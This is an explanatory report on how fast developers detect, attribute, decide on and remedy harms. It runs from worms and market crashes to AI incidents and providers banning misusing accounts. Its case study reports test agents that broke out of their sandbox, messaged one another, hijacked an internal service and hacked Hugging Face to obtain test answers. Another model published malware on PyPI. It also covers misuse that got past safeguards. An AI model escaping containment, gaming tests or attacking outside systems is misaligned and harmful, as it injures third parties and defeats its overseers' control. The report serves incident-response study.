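**Slammer** was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. An earlier worm, Code Red, had doubled every 37 minutes because it waited for each target to reply. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply. Within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. The worm did nothing except copy itself, but it caused flight cancellations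 and cash machine failures.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, a good response for a Saturday morning, but by then hardly any vulnerable machines were left to protect. The worm spread exponentially at first, then slowed after about three minutes as it clogged the networks it was using. At its opening pace it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in about two and a half minutes. The formula for spread therefore underestimates the response window when limits like this slow a harm's growth, which is an error on the safe side. The owners of these machines had only minutes to respond once the attack began, though they could have prevented the infection by installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

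**The flash crash** of 6 May 2010 had a threshold. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion in total. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of what followed. The programme was set to account for 9% of trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. At first other traders absorbed the sales. By 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

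At that moment the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the futures had almost recovered. The pause worked without anyone having to understand the cause, but it covered only one market. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders for those shares moved to other venues, where prices kept falling. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but few victims of an AI failure will be able to have the harm reversed in this way.

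Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, old code on that server began sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

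The harm accumulated steadily, but at about $10 million a minute. One of Knight's internal accounts had a $2 million limit on its holdings, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so on average they grew by that full limit every second. Staff had to diagnose the fault while orders kept flowing, and they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. In roughly the hour and a half before the market opened, the company's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

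CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update affected 8.5 million devices, a figure from Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024). Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

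Each computer's crash was a single complete event, but the total harm grew by an average of about 109,000 devices a minute. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed still needed repair. CrowdStrike normally released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff. It did not stage this type of update, which was meant to reach customers quickly, but promised to do so after the incident.

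### How estimates go wrong

Developers often have to measure growth from reports because they cannot count the events themselves. If people always report the same share of events, such as 1%, reports double as fast as events do. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) make this point about confirmed cases in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, but warn that a falling reporting rate can hide growth. If harmful events double every week while the reporting probability halves, the number of reports stays level. Reporting could fall when users get tired of complaining, or when a fault reaches people who don't recognise it. A news story can have the opposite effect and double the complaints about a harm that is not growing. Checking a fixed share of logs each day gives a steadier measure, provided the reviewers know what to look for.

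Reports also lag behind the harm they measure. Early in the pandemic, about nine days passed between infection and detection. Pellis and colleagues found that cases in Europe were doubling about every three days, so the epidemic could grow eightfold before the effect of any new measure became visible. In general, the true figure is 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) times the reported one. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* applies the same correction to deaths, where a three-week delay and a two-week doubling time make the count too low by a factor of about 2.8.

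An error in the estimated doubling time makes this worse. Most early publications on COVID-19 had put the doubling time at five to seven days. Someone who assumed six days would have expected cases to grow 2.8-fold during the nine-day delay, about a third of the growth that a three-day doubling time produces.

Doubling times change, too. In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, confirmed cases went from doubling every 6.3 days to doubling every 25 days in the first half of July. The outbreak was not necessarily coming under control, because changes in testing and reporting could also have slowed the count, as Mwenebitu and colleagues point out. Their scenarios for January 2027 range from about 2,400 cases to 10,800. An AI harm could speed up just as abruptly, for instance if criminals start sharing a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A developer should therefore plan for the shortest doubling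 time it finds plausible, and recalculate the window whenever new counts come in.

Faster measurement can make up for some of this uncertainty. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak in which the authorities adjust restrictions as case counts arrive. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions on average.

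## Measuring response time in four parts

After estimating a response window, a developer has to find out whether it can respond in time. It can do this by separately timing the four steps of a response: detection (noticing that something is wrong), attribution (finding the cause), decision (ordering a correction) and remediation (putting the correction into effect).

The company whose chatbot promised shoppers 60 days to return goods corrected the fault in three days. Suppose the faulty update went live at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday an employee reading the previous day's logs spots a wrong answer, and by 3 p.m. a colleague has traced it to the update. The product manager, who is travelling, approves a rollback at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, and the last shop gets the earlier version at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Detection took 24 hours, attribution 6, the decision 20 and remediation 22. Finding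 the cause instantly would have saved six hours, while letting the employee on duty approve a rollback would have saved up to 20.

### When each clock starts and stops

| Part | Starts when | Stops when | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm, or the activity leading to it, begins | Someone able to act notices | Logs that go back to the start, and the time when a person first saw a sign |
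| Attribution | Someone able to act notices | The team knows which model, account or flaw to act on | Model versions, account names, transcripts of what agents did |
| Decision | The team knows the cause | Someone with authority orders a correction | Who decided what, when and why, including decisions to carry on |
| Remediation | Someone orders the correction | The correction works everywhere | A list of affected systems and customers, with the time of each repair |

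The team usually has to work out the onset afterwards, from logs. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot date a harm that began more than 30 days ago, so its detection times will look shorter than they were. The team also has to choose which event counts as the onset. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the onset could be the break-in or the agent's first unauthorised step towards it. The earlier event is more useful, because it shows how long the developer had to prevent the harm.

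Detection time ends when a person who can act sees the sign, or when an automatic control responds to it. It doesn't end when a warning sits in an unread log, or when an employee notices something odd but doesn't know whom to tell. Attribution requires only enough knowledge to choose a correction. The chatbot's team had to know that the update caused the problem, but could work out why later.

Response time keeps running after a company decides to carry on, because the harm continues. Such decisions are easy to leave out of the records because they change nothing in the system. Without a record of them, nobody can tell afterwards whether the company was slow to notice the harm or noticed it and chose to wait.

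The four parts can overlap. A team can halt a harm before finding its cause, as happened in the flash crash when the futures exchange's software paused trading, and keep investigating while the system is off. It can also cut decision time to almost nothing by setting a rule in advance that certain alerts stop the system at once. The total should be calculated from the dates of onset and final correction, because adding up the four parts would count overlapping hours twice.

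### Why the average misleads

Computer security teams already keep similar figures. Mean time to detect is the average time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, and mean time to contain is usually the average time from discovery until the team stops the intrusion from spreading. Companies define the start and end of these periods differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Mean time to contain also combines attribution, decision and part of remediation, so a company with slow engineers can have the same figure as one with slow managers.

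An average response time can hide the slowest responses, which matter most. Suppose a team handled nine incidents in six hours each and a tenth in ten days, because the alert went to someone who had left the company. The mean is about 29 hours, well within a 48-hour response window, but the tenth incident overran that window by eight days. For an irreversible harm, the developer needs to compare the window with the slowest response it can plausibly expect.

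Delays also tend to occur together. If the chatbot's update had gone live on the Friday before a long weekend, nobody would have read the logs until Tuesday, and the total would have been six days even if everything else had gone as before. But the engineer who knows the system and the manager who approves rollbacks might also have been away that weekend. Estimating each part separately and assuming that only one will go badly underestimates the total.

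A developer with few past incidents has little evidence about slow cases. If 30 responses all finished within the window, the true overrun rate could still be as high as one in ten, by the rule of three. Drills can add to the evidence. In a drill, a colleague plants a harmless fault, preferably on a Saturday night, and the team measures how long it takes to notice and correct the fault. The onset is also known exactly, which is rarely true of real incidents.

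### An early plan for corrections

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed possible corrections and proposed a four-stage process, adapted from computer security, that determines whether anyone can use those corrections in time.

The first stage, preparation, takes place before onset and can shorten every part of the response. The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, writes down who does what, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. For example, the developer might decide in advance to hold an emergency meeting if there is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It could then restrict the model to customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else to an older model.

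Monitoring and analysis come next and cover detection and much of attribution. Staff sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", which are approved activities that look suspicious, such as a planned security test. During execution, they judge how serious the incident is, order a correction, contain the harm and repair the cause. In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, they test the repair before restoring service, then work out why the company failed to foresee the problem.

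Thresholds set too low produce so many false alarms that staff stop treating alerts as urgent, while thresholds set too high let real incidents go unnoticed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering outputs on weak evidence but requiring stronger evidence for a shutdown. That makes sense when a shutdown would cut off hospitals or emergency services. Pausing an internal test disrupts much less, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence.

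The paper leaves each company to decide who may order a correction, but offers some examples. At Toyota, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it. An AI company could likewise give several people the power to shut a system down. In one invented case, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions between 1 and 2 a.m. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers cuts off all but a few essential customers. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without waking them.

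The plan gives little detail on how fast each step should be. It also concerns released models, but the incident that best illustrates the four parts happened during a company's own testing.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Instead of solving the exercises, some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days.

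The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another, then reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this late in the month | Early signs do not reach the leaders who handle the July response |
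| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders link the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Detection and some attribution, then a decision to carry on |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It shuts the service down and revokes their access | A partial correction |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | A decision to resume |
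| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Onset of the activity that leads to the break-in |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | The harm takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI does not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert at 12:03 and begins stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | Detection, attribution to the tests, and the decision to stop |
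| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Attribution of the outside harm |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns the cause |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the whole family of research models | Most of the remediation |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version running and shuts it down | The last known version stops |

Detection took OpenAI eleven and a half days, counting from 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet. Attribution to the tests and the decision to stop them took another five and a half hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time went to finding the cause and how much to deciding what to do. Remediation took about ten more days because the company missed one version of the model, which brought the whole response to three weeks.

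The response window was far shorter. Agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, a little over three days after they reached the internet. They took their last recorded action there at 14:14 on 13 July. When the decisive alert reached OpenAI on 19 July, the break-in had been over for nearly six days.

The response still reduced the damage to OpenAI's own systems, which agents were attacking on the 19th, but even there five and a half hours was a long time. By 17:37, when staff began stopping the runs, agents had read 956 stored secrets and gained control of one of the machines that ran the research environment. One agent had solved its assigned exercise three minutes earlier.

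#### How Hugging Face stopped the break-in

Hugging Face ended the break-in without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents took their last action after the security team had cut network access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's response time, measured from the first theft of secrets early on Saturday, was at most about 58 hours.

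That was too slow to keep the agents out of its internal systems. The timeline quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single server to controlling parts of several server clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to hold material for the tests, and Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models or data.

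The company's software had picked up signs of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sifts its security data connected the signals and flagged the break-in. Later accounts differ about when this happened. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nothing connected them during the attack. Tech Trenches' blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system did connect them but failed to alert the on-call team. Both say the warning did not get the priority it needed. The early signs were also weak. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the first probes fell below the level at which staff would pass it on.

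Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Even a perfect weekday record under the old system would have been weak evidence of how well it would work that Saturday.

The accounts also disagree about when the response ended. Tech Trenches says Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 16 July, the day of its public disclosure, rather than on 13 July. The earlier date gives a response time of about two and a half days, and the later date gives five. To compare such figures, a reader needs to know whether containment means the attacker has lost access or the company has finished cleaning up.

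Finding out who was responsible took longer than stopping the attack. Hugging Face first lost time because commercial models' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the attack data. It then switched to an open model on its own machines and analysed its logs in hours rather than days, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

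The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet connected the attack to OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how they did so on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some access credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. Comparing such details on 17 July might have saved three days, though the break-in was already over by then.

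#### An earlier decision would have counted as much

By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity and linked it to an ExploitGym run, but it did not decide to stop. Counting only from 8 July leaves this out, which makes slow detection look like the whole problem.

OpenAI does not explain the advice to carry on. Staff may have taken the activity for a benign positive, since a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce hacking. Stopping that one run might not have been enough, because OpenAI could have started the same test again, as it did on 7 July. It would probably have had to pause all such tests until it understood what the agents were doing and had closed their routes out.

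Mean time to contain can make a response look good even when containment soon fails, as the response on 5 July shows. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 and brought a rebuilt service online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. Within 47 hours of that repair, agents were back on the internet. The staff had removed the weakness they knew about, but the agents found another. The leaders in charge had also restarted the tests without knowing what colleagues had seen in late May, which was important evidence. A team can avoid recording such a repair as a success by leaving the incident open until the repair has survived a period of normal use.

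OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but the evidence about its decisions in that period comes from the company itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the advice of 27 June or the response on 5 July.

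### New rules for pausing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company had in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI uses AI monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests.

A day would have been more than enough time under the rules OpenAI has since adopted. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These steps should take about an hour in total. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had decided that it must stop, but under the new rule a run should stop unless someone can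 show that it is safe to continue.

The estimate is more reliable for a repeat of this incident than for a new kind of failure, because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for and had already used that knowledge to improve the monitoring in its review. The rule also depends on someone answering the page, so the company is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds. It is also working on tools for finding and stopping every run of a given kind. Staff reported the model family shut down on 23 July, but the last version was not discovered until six days later, a delay that such tools might have prevented.

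These rules supply much of what O'Brien and colleagues left to each company, whether or not their plan influenced OpenAI. OpenAI now has a time limit for its most urgent decisions and plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the last stage, follow-up, METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. If companies recorded the four times for each case, together they would have far better evidence about slow responses than any one of them can collect alone.

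### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three sets of tests, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three cases.

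For the earliest incidents, detection therefore took 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April they began. Attribution took about a day once someone looked, because Anthropic had kept its models' transcripts. Anthropic decided to pause its tests before attribution was complete, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff in June had to establish what had happened first.

The incidents were also rare, involving only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. To find such cases quickly, a developer needs software that checks every run for a specific sign, such as contact with an outside computer.

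On 22 July, the day before the review, none of this would have shown up in Anthropic's mean time to detect, because that figure includes only incidents that someone has detected. A company can therefore have a good average while its worst incident is still running. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not previously detected the activity. They could begin their own remediation only then, several days after Anthropic had stopped the tests.

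At both companies, the harm came from tests run without the usual safeguards. People dispute what these incidents imply about releasing agents, but they show that a response window can open before release, as soon as a test can affect anyone outside the company. A developer that plans to find dangerous abilities through testing therefore has to compare response time with the response window for the test itself.

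One of Anthropic's incidents had a particularly short window. During a test, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public website from which programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security software automatically removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure. If Anthropic had reviewed its transcripts every night, it could have warned the victims the next morning instead of much later, but the package would already have run on all 15 systems.

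## How long AI misuse runs before providers stop it

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began with the companies' own tests. Developers also have to stop customers who deliberately use their models to hack, defraud or deceive people, usually by banning their accounts. Most public evidence about how quickly they do this comes from threat reports, in which providers describe operations they have disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

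Providers publish these reports mainly to help others recognise the same attackers. They write at length about who the attackers were and what they wanted, but seldom mention when anyone noticed them, so readers have to work out the response time themselves.

### Finding the dates

The useful dates are first known activity, detection, ban and publication. The first three are enough to measure how long the provider's part of the response took.

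A report's publication date gives only the latest possible date for a ban, which may have come much earlier. Anthropic identified one extortion operation in June 2025 and described it that August in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). It detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. The period a report covers can also give an earliest date. Anthropic's 2026 report covers only disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so if it describes misuse that happened in September 2025, the ban came at least two months later.

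Some of the periods and dates that Anthropic gives do not show how long misuse lasted. Anthropic found that a network of dating apps had used thousands of AI personas "over a two-week window in April 2026", but the apps may have been running for much longer. Anthropic also writes that it detected signs of a fake news network on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. That could be the day someone noticed the articles or only the day they appeared.

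The last two cases in the table come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the others from Anthropic. A dash marks anything the provider left out.

| Case | First known activity | Detection | Ban | Publication | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | — | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
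| Russian espionage, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | — | — | — | 10 September 2026 | — |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | —; used one stolen key for about three weeks | — | — | 10 September 2026 | — |
| Hacking of European political groups | Spring 2026; ran for a month | — | — | 10 September 2026 | — |
| Fraud through dating apps | April 2026 or earlier | — | — | 10 September 2026 | — |
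| Influence for hire through 70 fake news sites | Mid-2025 | 11 September 2025 | —; December 2025 or later | 10 September 2026 | Investigators |
| Russian state media on Moldova | Before the election of 28 September 2025 | — | —; December 2025 or later | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic's internal detections |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | —; fake news site registered 10 May 2026 | — | — | 10 September 2026 | Anthropic's internal detections |
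| Russian influence through a radio station in the Central African Republic | — | — | — | 10 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | — | — | — | 10 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Service giving virologists covert access to Claude | — | May 2026 | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Automatic filter |
| Chinese influence campaign on US data centres | — | — | — | June 2026 | — |
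| Chinese influence campaign on US tariffs | —; linked accounts on X date from late 2025 | — | — | June 2026 | — |

Only three of the thirteen cases have a detection date, and only two have even an approximate ban date. Anthropic did not say when the activity began in either of those two, so nobody outside the company can calculate a full response time for any of the thirteen.

The reports are more informative about who noticed the misuse. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion. It found five through its own investigations, two through what it calls internal detections, and two through outside tips. One tip, from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and its partner INPACT, led Anthropic to the operator working with the radio station. That operation had the widest reach of the eight Anthropic rated, scoring four on the six-category Breakout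 Scale, which measures how far such content spreads. This is only one case, but it shows that a provider can need outside help to find even an operation whose content is broadcast on the radio every day.

### The ten-day investigation of September 2025

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the coding agent Claude Code. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

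After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it found them and notified victims where it thought this appropriate. Some accounts therefore lost access before the investigation ended, but Anthropic does not say when the first or last ban took effect.

It is less clear when the campaign began. Anthropic says the attackers went unnoticed for long enough to launch it, but does not say how long that was. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, dates the campaign to September 2025. If it began that month, Anthropic detected it within about two weeks. But that date may only be the month in which Anthropic noticed the campaign, which could have started earlier.

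Even a short detection time would have been long compared with the attack. In one example of a database theft, the AI needed two to six hours to get in, copy the data and sort it, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At six hours of AI work each, 40 such thefts would fit into ten days. The bans came too late for organisations that had already lost their data, but they could still protect those the attackers had not yet reached. Anthropic does not say how many of the intrusions happened before it noticed the campaign, so readers cannot tell how many organisations the response saved.

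### What 832 banned accounts show

A larger sample might better show typical timing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the researchers summarised what the user did, matched it to MITRE's catalogue, and assigned a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

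The researchers don't report how long the accounts were active, but their record of what users did offers a rough clue. In 69% of the accounts, users had the model help them develop attack tools or other capabilities. Users in only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. Since building tools comes before using them, Anthropic may have banned most of these users before they did much damage. But some may have built a tool with Claude and then used it without Claude's help. In those cases, Anthropic would see only the preparation and could ban the user long after the attack.

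The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are giving AI riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Slower bans could also have contributed, because users who keep their accounts longer have more time to reach the later stages of an attack. But the typical account used 16 different techniques in both halves of the year, which is slight evidence against this explanation, since that number would probably have risen if bans had become much slower.

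The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue. An account that Anthropic banned after its first request would leave very little to match, so the sample probably contains too few of the quickest bans. Adding the dates of each account's first harmful request and ban would make this a far better source on response times.

### Why the known cases can mislead

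Threat reports leave out operations that nobody has found, which probably include many of the longest. Suppose 100 operations begin on 1 January, and the provider finds 60 after two weeks and the other 40 after 40 weeks. A report published in July would include only the first 60, with an average detection time of two weeks, while the average for all 100 is 17.2 weeks.

A provider could group misuse operations by the month they began, rather than the month it found them, and update each group's average duration as it finds more cases. An average that kept rising would show that early reports had understated how long the operations ran.

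Outside discoveries can also give a rough estimate of how many operations a provider misses. If outside researchers uncover ten operations and the provider already knew about six of them, the provider may be finding about 60% of operations of that kind. This works only if the two groups search independently. If both tend to find the most conspicuous operations, the true share will be lower.

Published cases are also not a random sample of the detected ones. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel, and these may well have run longer than an ordinary scam that a filter stopped on the first day. This bias makes providers look slower, while the absence of undetected cases makes them look faster, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures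 for the misuse it detects, so readers cannot tell whether a month-long operation is typical or rare.

Even after detecting misuse, providers often can't tell when it began, because their records go back only so far. In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could not use that search to date the start of any effort that began earlier. For some business customers, providers keep no content, so there may be nothing to search. When someone uses a stolen access key, the provider's records list the activity under the key owner's name, and investigators have to separate the thief's requests from the owner's before they can date the start.

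### Banning an account and stopping the harm

A ban ends a user's access to one provider's models through one account, so it stops the harm only if the harm depends on that access.

One Claude user, probably a consultant in Bamako, built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software. But the platform was already running on local machines with a different model, so the surveillance could continue.

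An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and a program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube months in advance. Banning the accounts would not stop the videos already scheduled, so Anthropic shared what it knew with the platforms that would carry them.

The harm from stolen data also continues after a provider bans the thieves. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Banks and cardholders have to deal with the stolen records, and how long that takes depends little on how quickly Anthropic responded. The Chinese espionage group also seems to have passed its access to victims' systems to other teams, which could continue without Claude.

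#### What happens after the ban

Banned users may also come back. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it more harmful. The request came through a service that gave scientists covert access to Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts behind it the same month. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, since such research can also lead to better vaccines.

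This response was very fast by the table's standards, and Anthropic's filter had worked on the original request. But the ban interrupted the research only briefly, and the service's operator regained access within days. The service also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's well-protected Fable model. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

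Providers can help one another find misuse. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because OpenAI had told it about a banned user who had returned to OpenAI's service. But providers cannot ban anyone from a model that runs on the user's own machine. In February 2026, OpenAI described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. In its June report, OpenAI recalled that China's strategy for such campaigns emphasises locally run Chinese models with public weights.

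For each case, a provider should record at least the date it banned the last known account and the date the harm to victims stopped. If the operator returns, the provider has to update the ban date. If it cannot find out when the harm stopped, it should say so, because otherwise readers are likely to assume the harm ended with the ban.

### Which misuse providers caught early

Providers have done best against influence operations that start without an audience. Operators need time to set up websites and accounts, and more time to attract real followers. Since they may use AI for planning and writing, the provider can see the operation before the public does. The company behind the 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most attracted little visible interest. If 11 September is the detection date, Anthropic took at least 81 days to ban the account.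 That was slow, but it still stopped the operation before it had built a genuine audience.

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts from the two Chinese campaigns. The posts may have been unpersuasive, so the low engagement does not prove that the bans came in time. X also appears to have suspended some of the campaigns' accounts without prompting from OpenAI.

Surveillance can be slow to set up as well. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that someone was using to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its builders had moved on to infiltrating private groups or hacking devices. Anthropic acted early in this case but late in the Mali case, which suggests that a project's stage matters more than the kind of misuse.

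Providers have much less time to stop an influence operation if it already has an audience or must meet a deadline. A former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles for established Russian channels and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic removed the accounts in December at the earliest, at least two months after the vote and too late to prevent any effect the claims had on it.

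Fraud falls somewhere in between, because the harm accumulates and a ban can still prevent part of it. During the two weeks that Anthropic describes, at least 25,000 people talked to the dating apps' AI personas, believing they were real people. Some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. A ban protects everyone who has not yet joined, but it can only limit the loss for those already paying to continue a conversation. Anthropic does not say how much money they spent, so it is hard to judge how late the ban was.

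Providers have been slowest, relative to the time available to prevent harm, in cases of data theft and extortion. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Yet they used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. Another criminal, a Russian speaker, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, so even a ban on the second day would have been too late for some of them.

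For attacks this fast, the provider has to block the harmful request itself. Anthropic now does this for some prohibited cyber activity on its most capable models. Only one case of misuse in its September 2026 report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. That is encouraging, but some attackers chose weaker models instead, and the report would not include any who got past the stronger safeguards unnoticed.

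## Comparing patching with attack speed in software security

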